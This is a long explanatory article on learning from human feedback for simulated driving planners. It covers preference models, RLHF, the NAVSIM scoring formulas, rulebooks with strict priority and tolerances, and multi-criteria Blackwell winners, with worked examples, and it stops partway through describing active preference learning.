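# Learning from human feedback in simulated driving: ranking candidate paths by safety, efficiency and traffic-rule adherence

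## What is compared, who judges, and how choices become a score

Learning from human feedback in simulated driving uses people's judgements of how an automated driving system drives to test or train it. A person watches two or more ways of getting through the same traffic scene and picks the better one, or rates each. A statistical model then turns many such answers into a score, which engineers can use to rank driving that nobody has judged yet. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) showed online annotators pairs of videos of the same car driving through the same scene in different ways, and asked which driving was more reasonable. For one pair, ten of the 14 annotators who answered picked video B. Helou and colleagues expected such disagreement and showed every pair to several people, because "there is no objectively best way to drive".

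The ego vehicle is the car whose driving people judge. A candidate path, which researchers usually call a trajectory, is one possible movement of the ego vehicle over the next few seconds. It includes timing as well as positions, so two candidate paths can follow the same line on the road and still differ because one brakes earlier. The planner is the part of the driving system that outputs the path. In an end-to-end system, a single neural network turns camera images into a path, so the whole network is the planner.

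"Simulated" covers several set-ups. In a driving simulator such as CARLA, a planner or a person controls the car and the scene responds. In rendered videos, like those of Helou and colleagues, the researchers fix all the movement beforehand and the annotator only watches. Researchers can also draw candidate paths over a recording from a real road, as Waymo, the robotaxi company, did to collect expert ratings. The medium limits what people can judge. Helou and colleagues warn that comfort and speed are hard to assess from a simulation, and in some of their own renderings it was unclear whether the car had hit anything.

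### Four criteria

People weigh several things when they compare paths, and each has at least one quantity that a computer can measure.

- Safety means staying clear of collisions and of situations that could easily become one. A common measure is time to collision: the gap to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is shrinking. With 20 metres to the car ahead and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, it is 4 seconds.
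- Efficiency is progress towards the destination without needless waiting, braking or lane changes. The simplest measure is the distance gained along the route in a fixed time.
- Rule adherence is keeping to traffic law and, in some studies, to road etiquette as well. Speed over the limit is the easy case. Helou and colleagues give it a violation score that is zero below the limit and grows with both the excess and the time spent above it.
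- Comfort is how the ride feels from inside. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, captures part of it: braking that builds up to 3 m/s² in half a second has an average jerk of 6 m/s³, and the same braking built up over three seconds has 1 m/s³.

Safety and rule adherence often favour the same path, but not always. A car that keeps to its lane, under the speed limit, alongside a pedestrian who is behaving erratically breaks no rule, but moving over a lane would be safer. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) raise this problem in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* when discussing a published scoring formula that penalised lane changes. Safety and the rules conflicted directly in an example from the videos of Helou and colleagues. One path passed much too close to a vehicle on its right, and the other strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 annotators preferred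 the path on the wrong side.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the planner receives a recorded scene and proposes a path, and a program scores the path against the recording. The other road users move as they did in the recording. The traditional score is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the proposed path and the one the human driver took. Such tests are fast and repeatable, but distance from the recording is a poor measure of quality. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that two paths can be equally far from the recorded one even if one is smooth and the other involves needless hard braking and acceleration.

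In a closed-loop test, the planner drives in a simulator and its actions affect what happens next. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, describe how a small fault can grow under these conditions. A planner that drives slightly too slowly loses perhaps 2% of its progress score over a four-second open-loop test. Over a whole route, the same slowness makes it miss a green light, wait through the red, fall behind schedule and eventually time out. If the ego vehicle cuts in sharply, the car behind may brake or swerve in a reactive simulator, whereas in a replay it follows its recorded path and the manoeuvre may look harmless. In *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway roadworks, the trade-off between progress and safety could appear only in closed-loop tests, because the recording fixed how far the car travelled in the replayed scenes.

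Closed-loop tests have their own faults. Wang and colleagues report that testing a model on CARLA takes hours of computing, and the same model's score can vary by about five points between runs. According to *LaWanle* (2026), CARLA's game-engine images and few scripted scenes also allow a planner to overfit to the simulator.

The NAVSIM benchmark sits between open-loop and closed-loop testing. The planner plans a path once from a recorded scene, and a program simulates the car following it for four seconds. The program scores the path on collisions, staying within the drivable area, time to collision, progress and comfort. The surrounding traffic still follows the recording, so Yang and colleagues class the first version as open-loop. In the second version, the planner also plans from views that the designers rendered in advance near the human driver's path, but it never receives a view that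 results from its own plan.

Wang and colleagues collected published results for planners with both open-loop and closed-loop scores to see how well the first predict the second. For displacement error, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop driving score across seven planners. The seven pairs of numbers they print give a value nearer to −0.14, and neither value is distinguishable from zero in so small a sample. NAVSIM's formula-based score, PDMS, had a much stronger correlation of 0.90, though across only eight planners. The main exception was SafeDrive, which had the best safety figures of the eight and came third on PDMS but fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, but that explanation is doubtful because SafeDrive had a higher progress score than two of the planners that beat it, and the closed-loop protocol behind these figures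 counts slow driving separately from the driving score.

### Why designers turned to judgements

The older approach is to write the score by hand. In reinforcement learning, a planner learns by trial and error to maximize its reward, which is calculated with a formula called a reward function. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications that trained driving systems this way and examined ten of them closely. They checked whether each reward function scored a car that crashes halfway to its destination above one that stays parked. They could calculate this for nine of the ten, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher. This can happen when the formula rewards every metre of progress and the crash penalty is too small to outweigh that reward. In a stricter check on tolerable risk, all nine allowed driving as risky as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

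Leaving a term out of the formula also does harm, though the harm is harder to notice. If the formula has a term for progress but none for the passenger's experience, it doesn't penalize the planner for harsh acceleration. Each added term needs a weight, and *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found little guidance on how to balance them. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their formulas by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Those formulas are old now, but Yang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the weights are still usually tuned by hand.

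Copying human drivers avoids the formula, but a recording contains only one path per scene. If the driver waited behind a parked van, it doesn't show whether pulling out at once would have been just as good, slightly rude or dangerous. Displacement error treats all of these as deviations, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this penalty on valid alternatives among the reasons why open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree. People also may not want a car to drive as they do. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis on learning from comparisons, cites research suggesting that they prefer an automated car to be more timid. A comparison between two candidate paths can include manoeuvres that no recorded driver made.

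### Forms of feedback

| Form | What the person does | What it costs the person | What information it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two candidate paths | Watching two clips and making one decision | Which path is better, but not by how much |
| Ranking | Puts several candidate paths in order | Keeping all of them in mind at once | The order of every pair: four paths give six comparisons |
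| Rating | Gives one candidate path a number on a fixed scale | Using the scale in the same way from scene to scene | The rough size of a difference, and whether even the best path is acceptable |
| Takeover | Corrects or replaces the system's control while it drives | Constant attention, and some risk on a real road | When the driving became unacceptable to that person, and one alternative |

A pairwise comparison carries at most one bit of information. A full ranking of four paths has 24 possible outcomes, so it can carry up to about 4.6 bits, but it takes considerably more effort. Bıyık contrasts comparisons with demonstrations, in which the person drives and supplies an action at every moment. He also describes several forms in between: choosing the best of many paths, labelling each path "bad", "neutral" or "good", or moving a slider to show how strongly one path beats another. People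 find it difficult to give consistent scores, although ratings seem to carry more information than comparisons. Knox and colleagues observe that it is sometimes still easy to judge one path better than another.

Takeovers are the hardest of the four to interpret because nobody sees what would have happened if the person had not intervened. A nervous safety driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, which makes the system look worse on miles per takeover but may prevent collisions. A drive without a takeover is also weak evidence that the passenger liked it.

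A preference pair is two paths for the same scene, with one marked as better. The mark can come from a person, a formula or another model, and Yang and colleagues' survey includes all three kinds. DriveDPO builds pairs from a safety formula combined with similarity to recorded human driving. VL-DPO has a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text and answers in text) choose the better path, and TakeAD uses moments when an expert took over. Of these three methods, only TakeAD builds its pairs from a person's decision about that particular drive.

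### From votes to a score

The standard way to turn pairwise comparisons into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each path a score r and assumes that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Rearranged, the formula makes the score gap equal to the natural logarithm of the odds. In the opening example B won by ten votes to four, so the best-fitting gap is

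r_B − r_A = ln(10/4) ≈ 0.92

and putting 0.92 back into the formula returns 10/14, or 71%. Only gaps have meaning here: adding 100 to both scores would change no prediction.

Scores also give predictions for pairs of paths that nobody compared directly. If a third path C beat B by the same ten votes to four, C's score would be about 1.83 higher than A's, and the model would predict that 86% of people prefer C to A.

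The score gap of 0.92 is only a rough estimate. If every annotator had tossed a fair coin, a split at least as uneven as ten to four would still occur about 18% of the time, so 14 votes on one pair are weak evidence of a real preference. If the vote is unanimous, the best-fitting gap is infinite, so in practice the fitting method has to limit the size of the scores or use votes on other pairs.

A deeper weakness is that the model attributes disagreement to unreliable choices. Bıyık uses a general version that covers any number of paths and adds a factor for how reliably a person picks the path they value more. With two paths, it reduces to the formula above. Under this model, the four dissenters share the majority's values and happened to answer differently. But they may simply prefer more cautious driving, and would vote the same way tomorrow. Votes on a single pair cannot distinguish these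 explanations, and one score per path averages over both. For groups with different aims, Bıyık fits several reward functions using rankings.

### The RLHF loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such scores to change how a planner drives. It goes round in five steps.

1. Propose paths. One planner, or several versions of it, produces different candidate paths for the same scene. The differences have to involve something people care about. Yang and colleagues warn that training brings limited improvement if the pairs expose no real trade-off, for instance between comfort and safety.
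2. Collect judgements. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026), which included RLHF among the methods it tested, people saw side-by-side clips of simulated cars with diverse driving styles, and the researchers stored their answers in a simple data file.
3. Fit the reward model. This is a function, often a neural network, that takes a path in its scene and outputs r. For each answer the fitting procedure computes −ln P(chosen path beats rejected path) under the Bradley-Terry formula, and it adjusts the function to make the total as small as possible. The result can score paths that no person has seen.
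4. Train the planner. The planner proposes new paths, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring paths more likely. Engineers often subtract a penalty for moving far from the original planner, so that it keeps the driving skills it already had. Some newer algorithms skip the reward model and train on the preference pairs directly.
5. Check the result. The planner drives in closed loop, and people compare its new paths with the old ones.

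The last step matters because training pushes the planner towards paths that the reward model scores highly, including ones unlike any that people judged, where r is only an extrapolation. If people reject a high-scoring path, their judgment becomes new data for the third step. Knox and colleagues' comparison of the crashed car with the parked one requires only two paths, and it applies to learned reward models as well as hand-written formulas.

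## Ways to combine safety, efficiency and rule adherence into one ranking

A reward model fitted to people's overall choices doesn't show how they weighed one criterion against another. Designers who score safety, efficiency and rule adherence separately have to decide how to weigh them, and the method they use can determine which path ranks first.

In this invented example, a van blocks one side of a two-way road with a solid centre line. On path A, the car waits behind the van. On path B, it crosses the line with a clear view of the road ahead. On path C, it stays in its lane and squeezes past with very little room. The scores, also invented, run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

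| Path | Safety | Efficiency | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: waits | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| B: crosses the line | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C: squeezes past in lane | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

No path is at least as good as another on all three criteria, so the scores alone don't give an order.

### Weighted sums

The simplest method multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With weights of 0.5 for safety, 0.2 for efficiency and 0.3 for rules, path A scores

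0.5 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.82

B scores 0.78 and C scores 0.70, so the car waits. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, B ranks first with 0.82, followed by C with 0.76 and A with 0.64. With weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, C ranks first with 0.88, followed by B with 0.74 and A with 0.64.

A weighted sum assumes a fixed rate of exchange between criteria. Under the first set of weights, 0.1 of safety is worth 0.25 of efficiency, whether safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9 or from 0.4 to 0.3. Most people would probably want more efficiency in return for the second drop. Small changes in the rate can also change the winner. If the designer moves 0.05 of the weight from safety to efficiency, B beats A by 0.780 to 0.775. The effect of the weights also depends on how each criterion is scored. If the designer had scored B's crossing at 0.7 for rules instead of 0.5, B would have won under the original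 weights, by 0.84 to 0.82.

Some compromises cannot rank first under any weights. Suppose a path D passes the van in lane at walking pace and scores 0.6 for safety, 0.6 for efficiency and 1.0 for rules. D beats A only if the efficiency weight is more than 0.8 times the safety weight, and beats C only if it is less than 0.5 times the safety weight, so no weights let D beat both. Yet someone who wanted to avoid any serious weakness would choose D, because it is the only one of the four paths that scores at least 0.6 on everything.

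The best argument for weighted sums is that people's choices can supply the weights. If someone picks B over A, then under this model

0.8 w_E > 0.1 w_S + 0.5 w_R

because B gains 0.8 of efficiency and gives up 0.1 of safety and 0.5 of rule adherence. Each further choice narrows the range of possible weights. Real answers are sometimes inconsistent, but a researcher can use the weighted sum as the score r in the Bradley-Terry formula and find the weights that make the answers most likely. Engineers can then read the weights and argue about them, which is much harder with a neural network. Waymo's point deductions, part of its scheme for expert ratings, have the same additive form.

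### Multiplied terms that act as a veto

In a weighted sum, enough progress can outweigh a crash, as it did in most of the reward functions that Knox and colleagues checked. Multiplying the terms prevents this, because one zero factor makes the whole score zero. *Driving on Registers* (2026) points out that summing terms allows compromise between them, for instance between comfort and progress.

The NAVSIM benchmark uses both. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced it, defines the score of a path as

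PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

- NC (no collisions) is 0 if the ego vehicle causes a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. Some collisions don't count, for instance when the ego vehicle is standing still.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance gained along the route, divided by an estimate of how far a car could safely have gone. The estimate comes from a rule-based planner. If it is below 5 metres, low progress doesn't count against the path.
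- TTC is 1 unless the time to collision falls below a threshold at some point in the four seconds, in which case it is 0.
- C (comfort) depends on whether acceleration and jerk stay within set limits.

The extended score, EPDMS, adds four terms and revises the one for comfort. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) and *Driving on Registers* give it the same weights:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

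- DDC (driving direction compliance) covers travel in the oncoming lane outside intersections. According to *CodeWAM* (2026), it depends on how far the car travels there within one second: less than 2 metres gives 1, from 2 to just under 6 metres gives 0.5, and 6 metres or more gives 0.
- TLC (traffic light compliance) is 0 if the car runs a red light and 1 otherwise.
- LK (lane keeping) is 0 if the car stays more than 0.5 metres from the centre of its route for 2 seconds. It also leaves out intersections.
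- HC (history comfort) replaces C. It includes the car's recorded motion just before the plan begins, so a jolt at the start of the plan counts.
- EC (extended comfort) compares the plans made at successive moments. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) explains that it penalizes differences in acceleration and jerk between them.

According to *PlanWAM* (2026), EPDMS also counts a term as 1 for the planner if the recorded human driver's path scores 0 on that term.

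To apply both formulas to the van, we assume that EP equals the efficiency score, C fails the time-to-collision check, and B is off-centre long enough to fail lane keeping. Every other term is 1, except B's driving-direction term.

| Path | PDMS | EPDMS, B crosses at 15 km/h | EPDMS, B crosses at 30 km/h | EPDMS, B and the recorded driver both cross at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
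| B | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

PDMS ranks B first because it has no term for the oncoming lane, which is part of the drivable area. EPDMS ranks B last, unless the recorded driver did the same. At 15 km/h the car covers about 4 metres of the oncoming lane in a second and loses half its score, and at 30 km/h it covers about 8 metres and loses all of it. Oddly, the exception applies only if the recorded driver scored zero, so if that driver had crossed at 15 km/h and scored 0.5, B would still lose half its score for the same manoeuvre.

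The exception therefore makes the verdict depend on one driver's decision that day. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the paper behind NAVSIM's second version, cautions that "human driving is not always a gold standard for safety". No one compared the three paths to produce these scores, so they don't show whether EPDMS agrees with people's judgements.

In both formulas, nothing can compensate for a zero in a multiplied term, but the terms inside the brackets trade off at fixed rates, as in any weighted sum. Progress can therefore make up for a poor time-to-collision score, even though time to collision is a safety measure. Under PDMS, a path that makes full progress with a near miss scores 7/12, the same as a path that makes no progress and keeps a safe distance.

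The veto is easy to defend for serious, clear-cut failures, and it makes the ranking depend less on the weights. *NAVSIM* found that the top three entries in its 2024 competition kept their places when all the weights were equal. This suggests that the choice of weights has little effect on the ranking of whole planners over thousands of scenes, but it is weaker evidence about the ranking of paths in one scene.

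A veto works badly when failures vary in severity or the situation leaves no good option. If every path ends in a collision with another road user, they all score zero, so a gentle bump ranks no higher than a crash at full speed. A veto can also fail a person who drove sensibly. Recorded human drivers averaged 91% on the full dataset, and some of the shortfall came from faulty annotations. NAVSIM excludes scenes in which the human scored below 80%, to filter out such errors and ensure that each scene has an acceptable solution. This also removes the scenes in which the formula penalizes competent driving most heavily.

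### Strict priority and rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe a method they used on self-driving cars at nuTonomy. They define a rule as a function that gives each outcome a violation score of zero or more, and a rulebook as a finite set of rules with an order of priority. The order can be incomplete, leaving some rules unranked relative to each other.

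Under the rulebook, path x is at least as good as path y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less. In symbols, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there must be a rule r′ above r with r′(x) < r′(y). When the rules form a single list from most to least important, this works like alphabetical order, and the first rule on which two paths differ determines which is better.

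If each violation score in the van example is 1 minus the path's score, the safety violations are 0 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.6 for C. Ranking by safety first, efficiency second and rules third gives the order A, B, C. No two paths tie on safety, so efficiency and rules don't affect the order.

Strict priority assumes that no gain on a lower criterion can make up for any loss on a higher one, but the designer doesn't need to put the criteria on a common scale. Only the order of the violation scores within each rule matters, so doubling or squaring every safety violation score wouldn't change the ranking. Unlike a veto, rulebooks can also rank bad outcomes. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring a collision with a person by the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car that can no longer avoid the collision still brakes as hard as possible.

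Censi and colleagues argue that priorities involving safety and liability should come from regulation after public debate, not from engineers. A rulebook suits this purpose because legislators can discuss whether one rule outranks another without discussing numerical weights. nuTonomy's own code had about 15 rules. They estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, in about a dozen priority groups.

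The main objection is that a tiny difference in the top criterion overrides a huge difference in a lower one. Path A, which waits indefinitely, ranks above B because B is 0.1 less safe. A would still rank higher if B were only 0.001 less safe, a difference that could be a measurement error.

The choice of rules matters as much as their order. Censi and colleagues give an example very similar to the van, in which waiting comes last. Their highest rule penalizes a path that stays blocked, and the rulebook has no general safety score on which waiting could rank first. The two rules below the highest one cover lane keeping and clearance from the obstacle. When the researchers ran a planner with lane keeping above clearance, the planned path stayed in lane and passed close to the stationary vehicle. The path crossed the lane boundary when they swapped the two rules.

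In another of their tests, strict priority led to a harder crash. Two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead, moving slowly towards a car travelling at 9.5 m/s that can brake at no more than 3.5 m/s². The car needs almost 13 metres to stop, so it will hit one of them. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where the car had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above collisions that others caused, it stayed in its lane and accepted the faster impact. Censi and colleagues present this as the intended result of a rulebook that accounts for liability, but critics of strict priority would also expect it. Helou and colleagues compared rulebooks with their annotators' choices.

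### Rules without an order between them

If the designer puts safety and rule adherence above efficiency but doesn't rank them against each other, path A still beats path B because it is better on both. A also beats C, because it is safer and follows the rules equally well. But B and C are incomparable, because B is safer, C follows the rules better, and no higher-priority criterion decides between them.

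Two paths tie only if their violations are equal on every rule, whereas an incomparable pair may differ a great deal, but the designer has left open which path is better. Censi and colleagues see this openness as an advantage, because a national rulebook can fix the essential priorities and leave the rest to each manufacturer. They also point out that some priorities could be learned from data. People's comparisons are most useful for pairs like B and C, which the written rules don't rank.

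A designer can complete a rulebook without reversing any strict preference it already contains by deciding which of two unranked rules comes first, adding a new rule below all the others, or merging rules of equal rank into one. The merge can be a weighted sum with positive weights. A rulebook can therefore apply strict priority between levels and trade rules off at fixed rates within a level.

### Rewards that preserve the ranking

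Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, so training on a rulebook requires converting its ranking of paths into numbers. The reward preserves the ranking if a higher-ranked path always receives more. Under strict priority, the smallest possible improvement on one rule must therefore outweigh the largest possible combined difference on all the rules below it.

With three rules this is easy. Count each violation in whole steps of 0.1, from 0 to 10, and calculate

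cost = 121 × safety + 11 × efficiency + 1 × rules

A one-step drop in safety adds a penalty of 121, which is more than the worst possible result on the other two criteria combined (110 + 10 = 120). The total penalty is 99 for path A, 137 for B and 726 for C. If the reward is minus the total penalty, the paths rank A, B, C, as they do under the rulebook.

The weights grow quickly with each added rule. With 15 rules on this scale, the largest weight would be 11¹⁴, or about 380 trillion. The 32-bit numbers common in neural-network training can represent every whole number only up to about 17 million, and a score combining seven rules can already exceed that. Rounding would then erase differences in comfort, the lowest-ranked rule.

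If violations vary continuously, no rank-preserving reward exists, even for two rules. Each level of the first violation would need its own interval of rewards to cover all the levels of the second, and these intervals could not overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a fraction that no other interval contains. But a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions, so the intervals cannot all fit.

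Uncertainty weakens the guarantee further, because reinforcement learning usually maximizes the average reward. Suppose a path is perfect nine times out of ten and as unsafe as C the tenth time. Its average cost is 72.6, compared with 99 for waiting, so training would favour it. The reward puts safety first when outcomes are certain, but when they are uncertain, a gain in efficiency can outweigh a risk to safety.

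### Priority with tolerances

Ignoring small violations is one way to keep the order of priorities without letting tiny differences decide the ranking. With a tolerance of 0.1 on safety, A and B both count as fully safe, and C drops out. If efficiency comes next, B beats A 0.9 to 0.1, and the car passes the van.

The tolerance isn't enough by itself. If rule adherence comes second, A wins at that step because it doesn't cross the line. B would then need a tolerance of 0.5 on rules as well, and that is not a small violation. To justify B, the designer has to say that getting past an obstacle can matter more than obeying a solid line, much as Censi and colleagues did when they put blockage above lane keeping.

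One of the two ways to define the tolerance is to apply it to the difference between two paths, but the preferences can then form a cycle. For example, path E crosses the line faster than B and scores 0.8 for safety and 1.0 for efficiency. B beats A because their safety scores are within 0.1 and B is more efficient. E beats B for the same reason. But A beats E because their safety scores differ by 0.2, which exceeds the tolerance. No path is best, and no single score per path can reproduce these preferences.

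A fixed threshold avoids the circle by counting only the part of a safety violation above 0.1. A and B then have no violation and E has one of 0.1, so B wins outright. This is still an ordinary rulebook with a more lenient safety rule. Censi and colleagues use a clearance rule of this type, max(0, C₀ − gap), which is zero whenever the gap to the obstacle is at least C₀. They suggest learning C₀ from data so that the car adapts to local driving habits.

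Priority with tolerances ignores a small loss on a high-priority criterion, but no gain on a lower one can make up for a larger loss. This seems closer to how people talk about driving than either a fixed trade-off rate or an absolute ban on losses, because few would call a careful pass around a van unsafe. The weakness is that a tiny change in score near the tolerance limit can change the decision. For example, if B's safety score were 0.89 instead of 0.90, the car would wait.

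Because the tolerance counts a safety score of 0.90 the same as 1.0, training also does not reward a planner for keeping the extra margin. The planner may trade that margin for speed and end up driving at the threshold in every scene. Restoring the original safety score as the lowest-ranked rule partly fixes this by breaking ties between paths that are otherwise equal.

### Comparing one criterion at a time

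The scores in all these methods usually come from a formula. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2020) instead uses people's comparisons, collected separately for each criterion. A person might say that one planner is quicker and the other has less risk of collision. If 70% of people find planner X quicker than planner Y, X's win rate against Y for quickness is 0.70.

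Their starting point is a method for a single overall question. Majority preferences can run in a circle, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X, so sometimes no planner beats all the others. The von Neumann winner is instead a random mix of planners that has at least an even chance of beating any opponent, and a theorem guarantees that one exists. If the three margins in the circle are equal, the winner uses each planner a third of the time.

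This assumes that a mix's win rate is the average of its parts' win rates. Bhatia and colleagues doubt that people judge mixes this way. In their example, 60% of people prefer a comfortable planner to a fast one. If averaging held, a half-and-half mix would win only 45% of the time against the comfortable planner. But people might prefer the mix to either planner because it is acceptable on both comfort and speed. An overall vote on the two original planners would not reveal this, so Bhatia and colleagues keep the averaging assumption only within each criterion.

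To combine the criteria, the designer specifies a target set, which contains every acceptable combination of win rates. For example, the set might require a win rate of at least 0.4 for both comfort and speed. Because the target applies to win rates rather than raw scores, a safety target of 0.4 means that at least 40% of people must find the planner safer than its opponent, but it doesn't measure how safe either one is.

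It may be impossible to reach the target against every opponent. The Blackwell winner, named after the mathematician David Blackwell, is the mix that comes closest in the worst case:

π* = argmin_π max_π′ distance(P(π, π′), S)

Here π is a mix of planners, π′ is an opponent, P(π, π′) is the list of π's win rates against that opponent, one for each criterion, and S is the target set. The calculation finds the opponent that leaves each mix furthest from the target, then picks the mix with the smallest such distance. Bhatia and colleagues prove that this is a convex optimization problem, which computers can solve efficiently. The number of answers needed for a given accuracy rises roughly with the square of the number of planners.

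### Why weights cannot always find the same winner

For any set of weights, there is a target set that produces the same winner, but some target sets produce a winner that no set of weights can. The proof by Bhatia and colleagues fits paths A and C of the van example exactly. Suppose everyone agrees that A is safer, C is more efficient and the two are equal on rules. The target is a win rate of at least 0.5 on every criterion.

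If the car always waits, its win rate for efficiency against C is 0, which is 0.5 short of the target. If it always squeezes past, its win rate for safety against A is also 0.5 short. If it tosses a coin each time to choose between the two, its lowest win rate is 0.25, so it is never more than 0.25 short. The coin toss is the only Blackwell winner when distance from the target means the largest shortfall on any criterion.

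A weighted vote cannot select the coin toss between A and C. A wins if safety has more weight than efficiency, and C wins if efficiency has more. If the weights are equal, A, C and every mix of the two tie, so the vote gives no reason to prefer the coin toss over the others.

The proof is sound, but the winner would be a strange way to drive, because a car that tosses a coin between waiting and squeezing past takes a dangerous gap half the time. Adding path B, the real compromise, doesn't help. If everyone notices that B is slightly less safe than A, B's win rate against A for safety is 0, the same as C's. With the same target, the Blackwell winner is still a coin toss between A and C that never uses B.

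The method does not assume how much of one criterion is worth a given amount of another. It makes trade-offs only between win rates, and the target set determines the terms. People can therefore answer simple questions without a common scale for speed and danger. However, the size of a difference matters only if it changes how many people notice the difference.

### The driving study

Bhatia and colleagues tested the idea in a simple driving simulator with an empty road, a road with cones and a road with other cars. They wrote five planners, each with a different hand-made reward function:

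- a slow planner that preferred the right-hand lane;
- a fast one that preferred the left-hand lane;
- a cautious one that avoided collisions;
- one that steered towards cars and obstacles;
- an opportunistic one that kept to the centre lane and tried to get ahead of other cars.

In the first phase, 50 people on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk compared all ten pairs of planners. They said which was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to crash. They also gave an overall preference, which Bhatia and colleagues defined as the planner a person would choose for a ride to their destination. None of the questions covered traffic rules.

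The cautious planner beat each of the others in the overall comparison, with 57% to 75% of the votes, so it was the von Neumann winner. It also won under all nine sets of weights the researchers tried, including the average of the participants' own weights. Those averages were almost equal, from 0.18 for conservativeness to 0.22 for collision risk.

The researchers chose two target sets before collecting any data, without input from participants. The first required win rates of at least 0.4 for collision risk, 0.2 for quickness and 0.3 for the other three criteria. The second required at least 0.25 on every criterion, with the win rates for aggressiveness and collision risk summing to at least 0.9. The Blackwell winner for the first target, R1, was a broad mix of all five planners. The winner for the second, R2, was 65% opportunistic and 31% cautious. The simulator ran each mix by drawing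 a planner at random every 18 time steps.

In the second phase, 41 people compared the two mixes with the original planners. Of these, 27 (66%) preferred R2 to the cautious planner, but 71% preferred the cautious planner to R1. R2 had no clear advantage over the opportunistic planner, with only 51% preferring it.

Bhatia and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.0298 for R2's win, and conclude that a Blackwell winner can outperform both the von Neumann winner and the weighted sums. The evidence is weaker than it appears, because they had two mixes and needed only one to win. A standard correction for two attempts doubles the p-value to about 0.06. R1 also lost by a wider margin than R2 won. The study gives some support to the method with one target set, but not with whatever set a designer might choose.

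The win rates in Bhatia and colleagues' appendix also provide a check on the averaging assumption. If it holds within each criterion, about 47% of people should have found R1 quicker than the cautious planner, but 76% did. About 44% should have found it less aggressive, but only 22% did. These gaps are large even for a small sample, although different people took part in the two phases. R1 may look more hurried and aggressive than any single planner because it switches between them every few moments.

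This probably explains why R1 did badly. According to the calculation used to choose it, R1 should have come closer to the first target than any single planner. But when people judged it, its worst shortfall was 0.10, on conservativeness against the cautious planner. The cautious planner's own worst shortfall was 0.09, on quickness against the fast planner. R2 came within 0.01 of its target against every opponent.

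Another weakness is that whether a planner meets a target can depend on the other options. The cautious planner missed the first target only because the fast planner was among them. If the fast planner were removed, the cautious one would meet the target without any mixing, even though its driving had not changed.

Conference reviewers of *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2020) focused on the target set. One called it ad hoc, and another noted that the result depended heavily on it but the paper gave no guidance on choosing it. A third suggested asking people for the target as well. The reviewers also thought the study was small, and one pointed out that the criteria overlapped, because less aggressive driving usually carries less risk of collision and quicker driving is usually less conservative. Bhatia and colleagues themselves leave open whether the target could be chosen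 automatically, and warn that a bad choice could lead to unexpected behaviour in the real world.

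## Simulator studies that learn from one person's choices

Bhatia and colleagues pooled the votes of about 50 people on five ready-made planners. An older line of research studies one person at a time, who makes a series of pairwise comparisons in a simulator. A program then estimates how much weight that person puts on speed, lane keeping and distance from other cars. Few people will sit through thousands of comparisons, so much of this research is about finding the ones that reveal the most about a person's preferences.

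*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for these studies. Its method is "active" because the program uses the answers so far to construct the next comparison, or query. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), gives the derivation and the experiments in more detail.

### Estimating one person's weights

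The score of a candidate path is a weighted sum of features. A feature is a number that a computer calculates at each time step and adds up over the path. Sadigh used five:

- closeness to the edge of the road;
- position within the lane;
- the squared difference between the car's speed and the speed limit;
- alignment with the direction of the road;
- closeness to the other car.

The features are the same for everyone, and the program has to learn the weights. It keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights rather than a single guess. At the start, every set of weights inside a ball of radius 1 is equally likely. The program then repeats four steps.

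1. It draws a sample of possible weights from the current distribution.
2. It searches for the comparison that should rule out the most weights. This means choosing the starting positions, the other car's movements and two paths for the ego vehicle.
3. It shows the person both paths and records which one they prefer.
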